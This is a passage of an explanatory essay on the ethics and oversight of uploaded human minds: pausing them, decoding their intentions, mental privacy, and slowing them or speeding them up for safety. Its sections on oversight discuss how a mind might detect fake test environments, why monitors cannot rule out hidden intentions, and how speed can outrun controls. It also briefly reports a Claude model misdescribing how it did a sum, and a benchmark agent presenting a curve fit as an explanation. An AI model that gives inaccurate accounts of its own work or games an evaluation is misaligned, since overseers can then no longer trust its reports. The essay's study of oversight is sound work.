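| Condition | What happens in the brain or emulation | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Activity continues, often with dreams | The sleeper wakes, or a noise wakes them |
| Anaesthesia | Activity continues in an altered form | The drug wears off |
| Deep cooling | Detectable electrical activity stops, but slow chemistry continues | A medical team warms the patient |
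| Pause | All updates stop | Someone with the file and a computer resumes them |
| Death | Activity stops and the brain decays | Nothing |

Bostrom and Shulman compare an emulation's survival to waking from a coma. In Live Science, Sandberg says that death is bad largely because it always involves an irreversible end to experience and identity. A pause ends neither permanently if someone resumes the mind. One could therefore argue that pausing is harmless. If Ada has 50 subjective years ahead of her, a ten-year pause only postpones them.

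Pausing an uploaded mind can shorten its expected life. Suppose one such mind, Ada, has a 2% chance each year of losing her files and hardware for good, whether or not she is running. She can expect about 50 more years of life. If someone pauses her for ten years, there is an 18% chance that nobody will be able to resume her, and her expected years of life fall to about 41. Good backups would make this reduction smaller.

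Ada would also lose time with other people. If her daughter was six when the pause began, she would be sixteen when it ended. Ada would have as many subjective years left as before, but she would have missed ten years of her daughter's childhood.

A paused upload would also depend completely on whoever could resume it. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, uses a definition on which someone is extremely vulnerable when they need something for a good life, only one other person can provide it, and that person is free to refuse. A paused upload fits this definition, and it can't ask for help. Airline passengers also depend on other people for their lives, but Chomanski points out that they choose to. The upload would be less vulnerable if several independent people could resume it, or if their freedom to refuse were limited. He argues that competing institutions would protect emulations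 better than a single central one. But having more custodians would also create more chances for someone to steal a paused upload.

How much a pause harms Ada depends on what she agreed to and whether it ends. If she agrees to stop for an hour while engineers replace a processor, she loses less than she would under anaesthetic, because she won't wake groggy or risk a reaction to the drug. She might even choose a long pause. In *Permutation City*, Paul's copy runs seventeen times slower than a human brain and considers being suspended until computers are fast enough for people to visit him easily.

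Pausing Ada for an hour without telling her could do damage even if she felt nothing. She might miss an appointment or lose control of a robot she was steering. Someone could also use the hour to copy or alter her. In the novel, Durham delays his copy's awakening while a programmer disables its option to shut itself down. The copy wakes feeling refreshed. When it tries to use the option, the lever comes off in its hand, and it learns from a note what has happened.

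If nobody ever resumes Ada, the pause takes away the rest of her life just as death would. She won't feel her life end, but the pause still harms her, as killing someone painlessly in their sleep would harm them. While her file exists, somebody could still resume her, which is a strong reason to store a mind instead of deleting it.

### Rules for consent

Bostrom and Shulman propose storing the full state of the most advanced AI systems whenever an operator ends a run, so that people could revive them later. If that costs too much, they suggest keeping enough information to recreate the state exactly. They think it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of a system's running costs on storage. For an upload that costs $100 an hour to run and one cent an hour to store, that budget would pay for only ten years of storage for each year of life.

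They also propose that a mind able to give informed consent should not work without it. A rule for pausing would need more, because a paused mind can't change its decision. Ada would have to settle the conditions in advance, including when the pause would end, who could resume her and whether anyone could copy or edit her in the meantime. She could also require an independent trustee to resume her if the operator missed the date. In an emergency, an overseer might have to pause her first and justify it afterwards.

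A Gizmodo article suggests that emulations might have "time-rate rights", such as a right to live in real time. Under such a right, the operator would have to justify every pause that the upload had not requested. This would also protect uploads that agree too easily. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if there is demand for compliant workers, an unusually compliant person could copy themselves until the copies formed a huge exploited class. An employer could keep thousands of these workers paused between jobs, with signed consent from each.

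## What could be learned by inspecting a mind mid-thought?

An overseer (a person or institution that watches a running mind and can pause it) could read every number in a paused upload's state. Neuroscientists have never had this kind of access to a living brain. Electrodes damage the tissue they pass through, and the fluorescent proteins that reveal a neuron's activity bind some of the calcium they measure, which slightly changes how the cell behaves. Reading an upload's state only copies numbers out of memory, so it doesn't affect the mind that resumes.

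An overseer could also run the same moment twice by starting two copies from one snapshot. Both copies would hear a question for the first time, whereas a person who is asked again has already heard it. If both copies get the same inputs and the overseer changes one thing in one of them, any difference between them comes from that change. Sandberg and Bostrom note that recordings of real nerve signals would let researchers feed identical sensations to different variants of an emulation.

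In the toy network of three neurons, for example, silencing C in one branch would prove that C slows A down. It wouldn't show what A's firing represents, if anything, which is usually what an overseer would want to know about a mind.

### From voltages to an intention

Suppose Ada borrows $500 from her friend Ben and promises on Wednesday to repay him on Friday. An overseer pauses her just after she promises and tries to find out whether she intends to repay him.

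| Stage | What the overseer does | Does it need a theory of how brains encode thoughts? |
|---|---|---|
| Voltages | Reads each neuron's voltage and each synapse's strength from the snapshot | No |
| Spikes | Collects the spikes from the seconds before the pause, by rerunning an earlier snapshot | No |
| Content | Works out which patterns of spikes stand for Ben, the money and Friday | Yes |
| Attitude | Works out whether Ada is planning to pay or only imagining it | Yes |
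| Conclusion | Claims that she intends to keep her promise | Yes, along with a view of what an intention is |

The overseer needs a record of the spikes because a thought takes thousands of time steps and a snapshot captures only one. If each neuron fires once a second, Ada's brain produces 860 billion spikes in ten seconds.

To find content in the spikes, researchers usually train a decoder, a program that turns brain activity into a guess about what someone is thinking. A simple one calculates

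score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ + b

where each r is one neuron's firing rate, each w is the weight the decoder gives that neuron, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights until the score is high when Ada is thinking about Ben and low when she isn't. This already assumes that firing rates carry the content. If the exact timing of spikes carries it instead, the decoder will miss it.

Finding the attitude is harder. Ada would think about paying Ben if she planned to do it, but also if she was inventing an excuse. A decoder for intentions has to train on examples where somebody knows what she intended. If the overseer labels the examples by what Ada says, the decoder will learn to count her lies as real intentions. If the labels come from what she does later, it will confuse liars with honest people who forgot. A 2007 experiment by the neuroscientist John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues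 avoided this problem by studying a simple intention that volunteers had no reason to hide. While in a brain scanner, the volunteers privately decided whether to add or subtract two numbers they had not yet seen. The decoder identified their choice up to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

By Wednesday evening, Ada might be thinking about dinner instead of the promise. Her intention would then be stored only in the strengths of her synapses, and she could still recall it on Friday. The snapshot would contain it, but a decoder that reads spikes would not detect it. Nobody has yet read a memory of this kind from the connections that store it.

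Even a good decoder would raise many false alarms. Suppose it correctly classifies 90% of sincere promises and 90% of insincere ones, and 5% of Ada's promises are insincere. Out of 1,000 promises, it would flag 45 of the 50 insincere ones and 95 of the 950 sincere ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged promises would be sincere.

### A chip with every signal on view

Complete data might make these steps easier. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this idea on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand. The 6502 and a near-identical chip ran early home computers and the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip, mapped its 3,510 transistors and built a simulation that could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. In the simulation, Jonas and Kording could record every transistor and wire, about 1.5 gigabytes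 a second, and disable any part.

Jonas and Kording analysed the chip with the standard tools of neuroscience. They disabled one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study brain injuries. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. A careless researcher might conclude that those transistors were specific to that game, but transistors perform small steps in arithmetic and logic that aren't specific to any game. Other transistors switched on more often at certain levels of screen brightness, although the ones that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it.

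The researchers also checked whether activity in one region of the chip helped to predict later activity in another, and found some real connections but missed others. Compressing all the activity into six patterns revealed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. None of the methods produced the explanation an engineering student would give, that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and applies it to numbers held in small stores called registers.

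The test was harsh in some ways. Jonas and Kording recorded only the start of each game, and they acknowledge that a program repeating a single operation would have made the results easier to interpret. An overseer could give an upload's branches simple tasks for the same reason. But the chip was a much easier subject than a brain, with only one type of transistor and no randomness. The researchers also started with the equivalent of an upload, because the wiring map had already allowed a perfect simulation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that complete data would not be enough with the methods of the time, though it doesn't prove that brains are impossible to decode.

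### What has happened since

Kording went on to co-write *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023), which proposes more thorough experiments that stimulate each neuron's inputs, separately and in combination, while recording its output. Haspel and colleagues think this is now possible in the worm *C. elegans*. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* also recommends starting with the worm. In an upload, the equations would already specify how each neuron responds, but the overseer would still have to link that activity to functions such as memory and decision-making. Haspel and colleagues call making that link arguably the holy grail of their field. Trying every combination would be hopeless, since a human brain has about 3.7 × 10²¹ pairs of neurons alone.

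*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) used a simulated zebrafish larva to test whether good predictions reveal how a circuit works. The fish watched moving stripes, and an AI system wrote and improved programs to predict the activity of 36 units in the fish's visual and movement circuits. The best program's errors were almost ten times smaller than those of standard forecasting methods. But its accuracy fell sharply when the fish saw a combination of movements that was not in the training data. The program had relied on links between neurons in one group, and the fish's circuit has no such links.

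The team then gave the AI system a map of which neurons connect, without the strengths of the connections. With the map, its best program worked much better on the new stimulus. It also correctly identified which connections excite and which inhibit, and its error in estimating how neurons affect one another was less than a thirtieth of the earlier program's. This is encouraging because an upload would come with such a map. But the circuit was tiny, and a decoder could fail as the first program did. A decoder trained on Ada's ordinary promises might learn to detect something that usually accompanies sincerity, such as calm, and then fail when she lies calmly.

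AI agents might eventually do much of this work. In *EurekaBench*, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 26 unsolved scientific problems, ten of them in neuroscience, and let them experiment on simulators. The best agents scored 47.4% for predicting new data, almost the same as the 48.8% for explanations that human scientists had found. When the researchers checked whether each explanation led to insights that experts considered important, the best agent scored 42.4% and the humans 69.7%. In a foraging problem, one agent adjusted the strength of synapses until the output matched and presented the result as an explanation.

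This comparison favours the humans, because some of the questions came from their own discoveries and the agents had only four hours per problem. An overseer would also know what to look for. When Geng and colleagues told the best agent the questions in advance on one neuroscience problem, insights added 32.5 percentage points more to its overall score.

Researchers can already read every value inside an artificial neural network, so they can test what this kind of inspection reveals before uploads exist. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) compares the people who study these networks with neuroscientists, since both study complex systems that work well but aren't built to be understood. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, but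 when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one. The researchers' method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *EurekaBench* includes three problems about language models, and its agents scored below humans for insight despite having full access to the systems they were studying. As of 2026, researchers can show that a particular pattern inside a network affects a particular answer, but they can't yet show that they have found every pattern that matters, so they can't rule out a hidden intention.

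### Starting from a known output

Researchers can learn much more from a circuit when they know what the signals at each end mean. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues modelled 127,400 neurons in a fly's brain. They knew which neurons detect sugar, and that a motor neuron called MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. They switched other neurons on and off in the model to predict which ones control feeding, then tested these predictions by using light to switch neurons on and off in real flies.

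In the largest test, Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was right about 101 types, or 95%, but always predicting no effect would have been right 87% of the time, because most types have none. Finding 10 of the 14 types that worked is more impressive. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could check, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this test.

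The exact wiring mattered. With the real connection strengths, tasting sugar activated MN9 in every simulation, but when the team shuffled the strengths at random, it did so in only one of 100. The model did poorly with some inhibitory neurons because its neurons stay silent until something excites them, which often leaves nothing to inhibit. It also failed to predict the role of a neuron that seems to use slower chemical signals, which the model leaves out.

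Decoding speech from human brains also depends on a known output. In August 2025, Erin Kunz, Frank Willett and colleagues at Stanford University published a study of four people with severe paralysis who had electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The participants imagined saying sentences without trying to speak, which produced a weaker version of the activity produced by trying to speak. A computer decoded the imagined words from a vocabulary of 125,000 with up to 74% accuracy. The researchers could train the decoder because they had told the participants what to imagine.

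The decoder also detected some words that participants hadn't been asked to think, such as numbers they silently counted while looking at shapes on a screen, but it made substantial errors with free-flowing inner speech. Even a perfect decoder would give an overseer only Ada's words. If she thought "I'll pay you on Friday", the overseer couldn't tell from the words alone whether she meant it or was rehearsing a lie.

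### Predicting without understanding

An overseer who only wants to know whether Ada will pay could skip decoding her neurons. They could start 100 branches from Wednesday's snapshot, run each one until Friday and count how many pay. Similarly, someone running the simulated 6502 can find out what Donkey Kong will show next without knowing what a register is.

If 93 of the 100 branches pay, the best estimate of her chance of paying is 93%. The standard error, a measure of how far such an estimate typically misses, is

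√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share that pay and n is the number of branches. Here it is about 2.6 percentage points. But the count doesn't explain anyone's behaviour. The seven who didn't pay might have planned to cheat, forgotten the date or needed the money for an emergency. Some of the 93 might have intended to cheat and then lost their nerve.

Comparing branches can reveal more. jefftk suggests assuring some copies of a person that a claim is true and others that it is false, so that each can think through one possibility without being distracted by doubt. An overseer could test Ada the same way by telling half of her branches that Ben has forgotten the loan. If 95% pay when they think he remembers and only 40% pay when they think he has forgotten, whether she keeps her promise depends heavily on whether she expects him to notice. This helps explain her behaviour, but doesn't show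 how her brain reaches the decision.

Silencing neurons in some of the branches would bring back the problem of the Donkey Kong transistor. If Ada stops paying when one group of neurons is silenced, that group might hold her intention to pay, or it might help her remember what day it is.

### Why reruns can mislead

An emulation needs randomness to stand in for the noise in a real brain. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that pseudorandom numbers, which a program calculates from a starting value called a seed, would be good enough. If all 100 branches had the same seed and inputs, and the software gave exactly repeatable results, they would all do the same thing, and the overseer would learn no more than from a single branch. Different seeds would produce a range of things Ada might do, but wouldn't show which one she will do.

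Because brains are probably chaotic, a small difference d₀ between two branches would also grow, at first roughly as

d(t) = d₀ × e^(λt)

where t is time and λ is the rate of growth. Suppose differences in Ada's brain grow tenfold every tenth of a second. A rounding error of one part in 10¹⁵ would then become as large as the signal itself in 1.5 seconds. Calculating a million times more precisely would delay this by only 0.6 seconds.

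So no overseer could predict on Wednesday which of Ada's neurons will fire at noon on Friday. Her decision could be far more predictable, though. If she is firmly committed to paying, she may pay in nearly every branch, however much the details of her two days vary. If many branches agree, that would be good evidence that her disposition is stable, at least in the circumstances the overseer tried.

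Noise can also spoil a comparison between two branches. If each branch takes its random numbers in order from the same list, and the overseer's change makes one branch use an extra number, every later number in that branch will go to a different neuron. The branches will then differ for reasons unrelated to what the overseer is testing. Programmers could prevent this by calculating each random number from the neuron's identity and the time step.

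The outside world is a bigger problem. To run Ada forward to Friday, the overseer has to invent everything that will reach her before then, including Ben's messages. If the real Ben tells her on Thursday to keep the money, the forecast will be useless. Connecting the branches to the real world wouldn't help, because Ben would start getting messages from 100 Adas.

Ada might also realise that her surroundings were fake. She could ask Ben about something only the two of them knew, and behave well if he got it wrong. If she couldn't tell a test from reality, the tests might make her more honest. An upload who knew that overseers ran 99 test branches for every real Friday would have a reason to keep her promise every time.

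As with trials of edits on copies, the overseer would also have to decide what to do afterwards with the 100 branches, each of which would be a person.

### Mental privacy and consent

In 2017, the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a human right to mental privacy, which would protect people from having information collected from their brains without consent. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete data that one of its headsets had recorded from a former senator's brain.

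An upload's host would hold the entire mind, whereas a headset collects only a little information and its wearer can take it off. In the Stanford study, one participant could keep the decoder switched off until they imagined the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98% of the time. A mental password like this wouldn't protect Ada, because an overseer with her snapshot could run any decoder without her permission.

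The encrypted homes that Christiano designed would give uploads privacy, but they would keep out legitimate overseers as well as thieves. As a compromise, the home could run an inspection program that Ada and the overseer have both approved, and release only a yes or no. Questions would have to be strictly limited, since 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities. Each answer would also be only as reliable as the decoder used to produce it.

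Ada's consent to an inspection would have to cover rerunning her mind as well as reading it, because an overseer could question hundreds of branches in different ways until one revealed something she had chosen to keep secret. Her memories also contain things Ben told her in confidence, and he hasn't agreed to have them inspected. If lenders turned away every upload who refused an inspection, Ada's consent would not be entirely free.

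An overseer inspecting Ada's mind might also find thoughts that she never acts on. She could consider keeping the money, feel ashamed and decide to pay. An overseer who punished her for the first thought, or edited it out, would treat a temptation she had resisted as if it were a plan.

Brain data is hard to interpret, which gives uploads some privacy for now but also makes informed consent harder. Ada might let an overseer keep a snapshot because nobody can read much from it, and 20 years later better decoders might expose the rest of her memories. Her agreement should therefore set a date for deleting the snapshot as well as limit the questions the overseer may ask.

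## Would running uploaded minds slowly make them safer?

Reading a mind's state takes an overseer time, and a fast upload could do a great deal while the overseer was still working out what it had just done. Slowing the upload down looks like a simple precaution. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. A mind is more dangerous if it acts faster than other people can respond.
2. Running it slowly gives them time to respond.
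3. Overseers can use that time well.
4. Someone can enforce the slowdown.

### Processes that outrun their controls

In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg describes two gaps that fast computing creates. A cybernetic gap opens when a process runs faster than whatever controls it. An ethical gap opens when computers run faster than people can decide what goals the computers should pursue.

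Cybernetic gaps are older than computers. A sailor who reacts too late to a boat's turning will oversteer, making the boat swing from side to side. An empire loses a distant province if rebels can dig in before the capital hears of the revolt and sends an army, which is a reason to let local governors act on their own. In finance, automated traders cut their delays from seconds around 2000 to milliseconds by 2010. In October 2013, the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War of forty years earlier, and the price of oil jumped. Checking the message would have taken traders too long, and once the price was moving, it no longer made sense to trade on the truth alone.

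People also need time to decide what is right. As the rest of a drone system gets faster, the pilot who has to judge whether to fire becomes its slowest part. Sandberg notes that the pilot gets the blame both for poor performance and for questionable moral choices. A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, roughly long enough for the two governments to talk by telephone, but only five minutes to fly between Islamabad and Delhi.

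If an overseer takes a time R to notice a problem and respond, an upload has R × k of subjective time before the response comes. With a response time of ten minutes, an upload has almost seven days at k = 1,000, ten minutes at human speed, and six seconds at k = 0.01. Laws take longer. If a parliament needs two years to agree on what uploads may do, they live through 2,000 years at k = 1,000 and about a week at k = 0.01.

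AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares this with a car's stopping distance. The car covers part of that distance before the driver touches the brake, so even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to react. An upload stops within one time step of being paused, so almost all of its stopping distance comes from the overseer's reaction time.

AI Impacts also lists objections, including that technology may speed up responses to dangers as well as the dangers themselves. For example, an airbag's control unit makes cars safer by deciding whether to fire the airbag within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, far too fast for the driver to be involved. Safety therefore depends on how fast a mind runs compared with its controls. Either slowing the mind or speeding up the controls can close the gap.

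### How much of the danger comes from speed?

Bostrom and Shulman warn that if societies of fast minds had wars and revolutions as often as human societies have, but on digital timescales, nobody could expect to live out a normal human lifespan in peace. Suppose such a society has one great upheaval every 50 subjective years. At k = 1,000, there would be one every 18 days, and a biological human who lived to 80 would have to survive 1,600 of them.

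The danger from a single fast mind is harder to judge. In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, Critch recommends using slow-motion footage, in which people hardly move, to show how the world might look to a much faster mind. Commenters reply that such a mind would still have to wait for machines and people. Moving a drone 100 times as fast takes at least 10,000 times the energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. Others point out that a fast mind could talk to thousands of other people while it waits, giving each its full attention.

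*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* considers a room from a Japanese cartoon in which time passes faster than it does outside. It finds surprisingly few uses for the room, partly because the people inside suffer severe penalties. It argues that most of these penalties would not apply to an emulation, which could therefore make good use of extra speed. Extra speed seems to add the most danger when a mind works on software, trading or conversation, and much less when it has to build something physical.

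Some harms don't depend on speed. If Ada had the authority to approve a dangerous experiment, her approval would do the same damage whether she took a second or two minutes to give it. If she revealed a secret, running her slowly would not make it secret again. Slowing her would help only if an overseer could recognise the mistake before she finished making it.

### What a hundredfold slowdown provides

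At k = 0.01, an overseer has 100 seconds for each of Ada's subjective seconds. A sentence that would take her five seconds to say takes more than eight minutes, and an eight-hour working day takes 33 days. An overseer who left her running for eight hours would miss less than five minutes of her subjective time.

The slowdown applies only to Ada's thinking, though. If she starts a trading program, it runs at full speed, and her emails arrive as quickly as anyone else's. Overseers who want extra time to respond to her actions also have to control when those actions take effect.

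Slowing a mind can even make it more dangerous if other people depend on its reactions. Sandberg warns that a controller too slow for what it controls may suddenly become worse than useless. If Ada normally responds to an alarm in two seconds, at k = 0.01 she needs more than three minutes. An operator would have to relieve her of such duties before slowing her down.

Overseers also might not use the extra time well. Watching someone take eight minutes to finish a sentence is dull, and people are bad at paying attention to dull things. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer on a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. An overseer could avoid the boredom by recording Ada for 100 minutes and then reviewing the whole subjective minute at normal speed. However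 long the overseer waits, though, current methods can't rule out a hidden intention, even with full access to a mind's state.

Overseers would also learn about Ada's character more slowly. Sandberg observes that the time needed to find a bug in software depends on how long the software typically runs between failures. At k = 0.01, a fault that appeared about once per subjective year would show up about once a century. Ten wall-clock years of good behaviour would cover only about five weeks of Ada's subjective time.

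Sandberg uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which last as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, and transition risks, which come from passing through a change. A slower pace reduces transition risks by allowing more time to prepare, but it increases state risks. Suppose uploaded scientists need ten subjective years to develop a defence against a type of catastrophe with a 0.2% chance of happening each year. At human speed, the chance that it happens before they finish is 2%. At a tenth of human speed (k = 0.1), they need a century, and the chance rises to 18%.

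### A hundred slow copies

An operator who had to run uploads at k = 0.01 could make up for it by running more of them. A hundred such copies produce one subjective second of thought every wall-clock second, as much as a single mind at human speed. For n uploads at speed k, the number of overseers at work at any moment has to be

overseers = n × k × r

where r is the number of hours an overseer needs to review one subjective hour of thought. The table assumes that r is 3.

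| Uploads | Wall-clock time per subjective second | Subjective hours of thought per wall-clock hour | Overseers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at k = 1,000 | 0.001 seconds | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 at k = 1 | 1 second | 1 | 3 |
| 1 at k = 0.01 | 100 seconds | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 100 at k = 0.01 | 100 seconds | 1 | 3 |

A single slow upload needs few overseers only because it thinks so little. Each subjective hour of thought still takes three hours to review, so running uploads slowly gives overseers more time to react but doesn't reduce their work for the same amount of thinking. Checking a random sample of the uploads' thoughts could save labour, but it would save just as much at any speed.

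Many slow copies could not fully replace one faster mind, because some work has to happen in order. If 90% of a project can be divided among them, Amdahl's law implies that 100 copies will finish it about nine times as fast as one copy would. If each copy runs at 1% of human speed (k = 0.01), the team would still take about eleven times as long as one mind at human speed. A speed limit therefore holds back long chains of reasoning but does little to slow work that divides easily, such as answering thousands of separate messages.

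Whether operators would want all these copies depends on what the copies cost. *Scales*, a chapter of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, says that the cost of running an upload should be nearly proportional to its speed over a wide range, so a hundred slow copies would cost about as much as one at human speed. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) estimates that each of the first uploads would need about 20,000 high-end GPUs, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory, at roughly $40,000 an hour. Slowing an upload frees no memory, so each subjective hour at k = 0.01 would cost about $4 million. Early operators would therefore have little reason to run even one upload slowly unless someone made them.

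### Slow by nature or slow by law

At first, hardware might limit the speed of uploads without any rule. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that early uploads could run at about five times human speed at most. At that speed, the computers have 20 microseconds to compute each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time, and updating the neurons takes about 11 microseconds. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the update. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived early, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

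This protection depends on which technology arrives last. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 possible futures from rough guesses about hardware, scanning and neuroscience. Computing power was the last obstacle in 56% of the futures where emulation succeeded. In those futures, people would see emulations of smaller animals first and have plenty of warning. In another 35%, neuroscience came last, so a sudden breakthrough could arrive when there was already enough spare computing to run many uploads or very fast ones. The percentages depend heavily on the guesses, but they give a reason not to count on the first uploads being slow.

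Once fast uploads were possible, their owners would have strong reasons to use them. Sandberg cites estimates that a lead of one millisecond in share trading may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In a market where the fastest competitor takes nearly everything, firms may even pay for more speed than is efficient. Salamon similarly argues in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* that arms races can reward developers for giving up safety to gain speed.

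Suppose two firms each earn $5 million a year if both run their uploads slowly. If only one runs them fast, it earns $8 million and its rival earns $1 million. If both run them fast, accidents reduce their earnings to $3 million each. Each firm earns more by running fast whatever the other does, so both run fast and earn $3 million instead of $5 million.

A regulator could change this with a fine if the expected fine exceeds the $3 million a firm gains by being the only one to break the limit. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to be more than $6 million. Speed limits of this kind already exist in finance. The American stock exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. IEX can easily enforce the delay because every order has to pass through its own equipment. A speed limit on uploads would be harder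 to enforce because an upload can do most of its thinking on a computer the regulator doesn't own.

Slowing down only uploads might also achieve little if fast AI systems were already doing the work, because the world would still change quickly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the 20,000 GPUs needed for one upload could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

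### Checking someone else's computer

The first uploads would be hard to hide because of the power they would use. A high-end GPU draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them would draw up to 14 megawatts, about the average use of 12,000 American homes. As hardware improved, an upload might fit in a smaller building or eventually a single room, and inspectors would have to look inside the machine.

On reversible hardware, where faster thought takes more energy, a power meter could give a clue to an upload's speed. A thermometer could too, because a faster mind would heat up sooner, as *First person em shooter*, Hanson's blog post about a combat game for uploads, notes. In the earlier example of a reversible computer that draws 20 watts at human speed, 100 copies at k = 0.01 would draw 0.2 watts in total, so a meter could distinguish them from a single mind at human speed. Conventional hardware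 saves no energy by running slowly, so a meter there would give little indication of how many minds shared the machine.

Bostrom and Shulman argue that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could run a digital mind, including private computers. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that has full access to the machine, reports only whether it has found a crime, and then discards its memories of the visit. Anyone could study the inspector's source code beforehand. They acknowledge that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

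An agreement between rival states would be harder to check, because each would suspect the other of tampering with the inspector. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the two sides could build an enforcement program together, but this fails if one side can't detect a flaw that the other has planted. Alternatively, the less expert side could design the program and the more expert side could examine it, but then the less expert side must be able to build one that works.

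Inspectors would also need to be careful about what they publish. Sandberg cites a model of several teams racing to build a powerful AI, in which public information about rivals' progress increases the danger. A report that a firm is keeping to its speed limit could reassure competitors, but a report on its research progress might push them to hurry.

### What slowness does to a person

At k = 0.01, Ada would miss her daughter's childhood much as she would during a long pause. A six-week election campaign would feel like ten hours to her. She could still exchange letters, but a friend who telephoned would wait minutes for each sentence. Sandberg notes that the slowest participant sets the pace of any interaction, and that organisations tend to leave slow responders out. A slowed person might therefore have almost no influence, even if she kept all her formal rights.

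Slowing uploaded people to protect others resembles what Bradley and Saad call wrongful stunting. In their story of Emma, the emulation developed by trial and error, the company limits her abilities for reasons that don't benefit her. Doing that to a human would be wrong. The company can't easily justify it as self-defence, since it created the danger by creating her. The objection is strongest against slowing every upload, including those who have given nobody reason to fear them.

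One reply is that public safety sometimes justifies restricting innocent people, as in a quarantine. Governments usually limit how long a quarantine lasts and may compensate the people they confine. Bostrom and Shulman think that AI systems restricted for public safety may be owed compensation, which could come after the danger has passed. The same reasoning applies to uploads. But if Ada were slowed while her daughter grew up, she would miss her daughter's childhood, even if the operator later gave her extra years at whatever speed she liked.

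Limiting uploads to human speed (k = 1) would avoid most of this harm. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that an uploaded human could be both very powerful, through fast thinking, and disconnected from humanity. Running uploads at human speed addresses both worries. They could talk to their families, and courts, auditors and police already work at a pace suited to human thought. Slowing an upload further would give overseers more time, but each step below human speed would cut the upload off from more of its life. It seems reasonable to require specific evidence of danger before slowing an upload below human speed.

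### Other ways to gain time

Scheduled pauses could give an upload the same average speed as running slowly, with less isolation. If Ada ran at human speed for one hour in every hundred, her average speed would be k = 0.01, and overseers would have 99 hours to review each hour of her thought. She could also have an ordinary conversation with her daughter about every four days. But she would act as fast as anyone else during that hour, so overseers would have to delay her more consequential decisions until they had reviewed them. These pauses would need the same protections as any others, including a fixed time for resuming her.

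Automatic pauses would respond faster than an overseer could. Stock exchanges use a similar safeguard, circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Sandberg points out that such a rule catches only the events its designers described in advance and can create a false sense of security. A trigger that is too sensitive would stop Ada needlessly, while one that is too lax would miss real trouble. Automatic pauses are most useful for dangers that are easy to define, such as an upload trying to use a machine without permission.

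Another option is to let Ada think at normal speed but delay her actions. If she works for eight hours and writes 2,000 words, an overseer can read them in about ten minutes, whereas reviewing all her thoughts would take 24 hours at the rate in the table. Ada also keeps her mental privacy and a normal pace of life. However, she can plan in private, and the overseer might not recognise a harmful proposal. The delay could depend on the stakes, with none for a chat and several weeks for anything irreversible. Irreversible choices deserve the longest delay because people will probably know more later and might then choose differently.

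None of these measures limits the number of uploads. A cap on total computing would, because it restricts n × k, the amount of thought produced per hour. A cap of 100 would allow 100 uploads at human speed or 10,000 at k = 0.01, and governments could also limit the speed of each mind. They could start with the few factories that can make the most advanced chips, but they would have to keep revising the cap as software improved. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the computing needed for one upload at 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and cites an estimate that 10¹⁵ might be enough to do the brain's cognitive work. If software improved that much, the same hardware could run hundreds of times as many minds, or run some of them much faster.

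## Would running trusted minds fast make the world safer?

Instead of slowing uploads down, a government or company could upload a few careful people and speed them up. They might work out how to control a dangerous technology, or spend subjective decades on a difficult decision, before the rest of the world had to act.

Salamon compares the situation to an arms race. The United States was four years ahead of any other country in building a nuclear bomb. If the leader of a similar race had uploads running at k = 1,000, the uploads would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures during a four-year lead. Salamon adds that computers would seem slower to fast uploads, so they could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were testing.

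Yudkowsky's *Faithful simulation* treats uploading as a possible pivotal act, a single step that would greatly improve humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI. In this version, an AI built only to carry out assigned tasks would upload the people and run them.

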